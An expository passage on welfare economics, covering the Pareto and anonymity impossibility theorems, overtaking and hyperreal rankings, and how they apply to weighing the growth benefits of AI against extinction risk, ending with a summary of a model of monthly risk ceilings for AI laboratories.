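Several theorems show why a planner who treats all generations equally would have difficulty giving each future a score and averaging the scores, although doing so would make ranking easier.

A score for ranking futures meets the strong *Pareto* condition if it rises whenever some generation gains and nobody loses. Diamond proved in 1965, crediting Yaari, that such a score must favour earlier generations if it is also continuous, meaning that futures that differ only slightly get similar scores. Basu and Mitra showed in 2003 that, even without continuity, no numerical score can meet both strong Pareto and *anonymity*, which requires the score to stay the same when two generations swap places.

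The second result can be proved by labeling the generations with all the fractions between 0 and 1. Each number z between 0 and 1 then defines a future in which the generations with labels below z have good lives and the rest have bad ones. Improving one of the bad lives must raise that future's score, but the score must stay below that of every future with a higher z, because those futures have infinitely many more good lives and swapping generations can place the improved life among them. So each z has its own gap between the scores before and after the improvement, and no two gaps can overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, but there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the number line can't fit a gap for every z. Koopmans described this difficulty in 1960 as "not enough room in the set of real numbers", in a passage that Cai and Nitta quote in *Treating the Future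 Equally*.

Overtaking satisfies both of Basu and Mitra's conditions when time is divided into separate years, so no score can represent it. The planner therefore can't score survival and extinction separately and then average the two scores.

A score can sometimes satisfy a weaker Pareto condition. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) considers the condition that a future ranks higher if all but finitely many generations are better off in it. According to the paper, whether a score exists depends on the strength of the condition and on which levels of utility are possible. Petri (2019), for example, found a score that satisfies one weak condition when utility can take only finitely many values. In the AI models, utility varies continuously, so Petri's result doesn't cover them.

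Someone might give up scores but still want a complete ranking, one that compares every pair of futures, including C and D. Svensson showed in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying anonymity and Pareto exist. But Zame (2007) and Lauwers (2010) showed that their existence depends on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that certain objects exist without describing them. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) explains this dependence and proves a similar result for a weaker Pareto condition. Any such ranking would yield a *non-Ramsey set*, a way of sorting the infinite sets of whole numbers into two groups so that every infinite set has infinite subsets in both, and nobody can write down an explicit example of one.

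One way to complete the ranking is to use hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. Cai and Nitta use them to solve Ramsey's saving problem without discounting. Their construction needs a *free ultrafilter*, a rule that decides for every set of dates whether it counts as almost all dates. Ranking C and D by their running totals under such a rule means choosing whether the odd years or the even years count as almost all dates. C comes out ahead if the odd years do and D if the even years do, but nothing about anyone's wellbeing favours either choice. Cai and Nitta's result doesn't depend on this choice, because they also check the saving plan with an overtaking rule.

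### Is a partial ranking enough?

Policy may not need a complete ranking. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* notes that comparing pairs of futures would be enough, provided that someone can carry out the comparison. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) points out that a ranking nobody can construct gives a policymaker no usable information. By that standard, overtaking is better than a complete ranking that exists only in principle, because anyone can calculate two running totals.

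This defence works well for the AI gamble, which has only two options. With constant growth and CRRA utility, the two running totals do not keep switching order forever, so overtaking ranks the two options for every combination of γ and δ in the shared example.

The overtaking criterion can fail to rank futures if growth is irregular. Suppose that growth with AI alternates between 10% and 2%, and each spell lasts ten times as long as the one before. With log utility and no discounting, the planner accepts extinction risks below about 40% and rejects those above about 77%. Between those levels, the choice with the higher running total of expected welfare keeps changing forever, so overtaking can't rank the two. Both choices are weakly maximal, so that weaker standard permits either. Such long spells are artificial, but they show that the gap in the ranking can cover a wide range of risks.

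Another problem is that with more than two options, there may be no best one. Suppose safety research lowers the risk each year but never eliminates it. With log utility, launching the AI a year later is always better, because the safer launch's running total of expected welfare eventually overtakes the earlier launch's. No launch date is therefore best. Never launching isn't best either, because it leaves growth at 2%, which is worse than launching once the risk is below 80%.

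Gale's cake example has the same structure. A society must divide a fixed cake among infinitely many generations, and each extra slice a generation gets is worth less to it than the one before. Any unequal division can be improved by sharing more evenly, but perfectly equal shares give everyone nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example to show that an undiscounted problem may have no best plan. The planner then has to settle for a plan that is good enough, and the overtaking criterion doesn't determine what counts as good enough.

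### Limiting the risk instead

A planner could also set a maximum risk instead of comparing totals. For example, a rule that allowed a one-off extinction risk of at most 1% would give the same limit for every value of γ, every discount rate and every growth rate, even if welfare were infinite. The planner would still need some test of the benefits, because the rule alone would permit a 0.9% risk from an AI that made nobody better off. It would be enough to require that the future with the AI, if the AI were safe, be better than the future without it. The planner could often use overtaking to establish this without measuring how much better it would be.

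Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a limit of this kind for AI companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had proposed a cap of perhaps 1% a month on the existential risk that each leading company may create. Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power among improving its AI, doing safety research and serving customers. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control, which is broader than extinction.

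Gan takes most of the scenario's key figures from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the laboratory's AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under one policy Gan considers, the laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research and then develops the AI at the usual pace, putting all its spare computing power into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

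Those figures assume that safety research is 69% as productive as in Gan's main calibration, the lowest level at which this policy keeps risk under the ceiling. Below 57%, no policy could both keep risk under the ceiling and limit the delay to a year. Nobody has measured this productivity, so the most important unknown is now how quickly research can make AI safer, rather than the value of enormous wealth.

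Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately and doesn't convert one into the other. This avoids the infinite totals, but the ceiling then has to be set on some other basis. Gan sets it at 4.9% a month for three companies together, so that staying under it uses up the year that the leading country could delay before a rival caught up. The ceiling therefore depends on competition between countries, and a different lead over the rival would change it even if the benefits and dangers of AI stayed the same.

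A monthly ceiling also permits much more total risk than its size suggests. Thirty months at 4.9% would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The safety-first policy reaches 8% because its risk stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. To limit the total, a regulator would have to cap cumulative as well as monthly risk.
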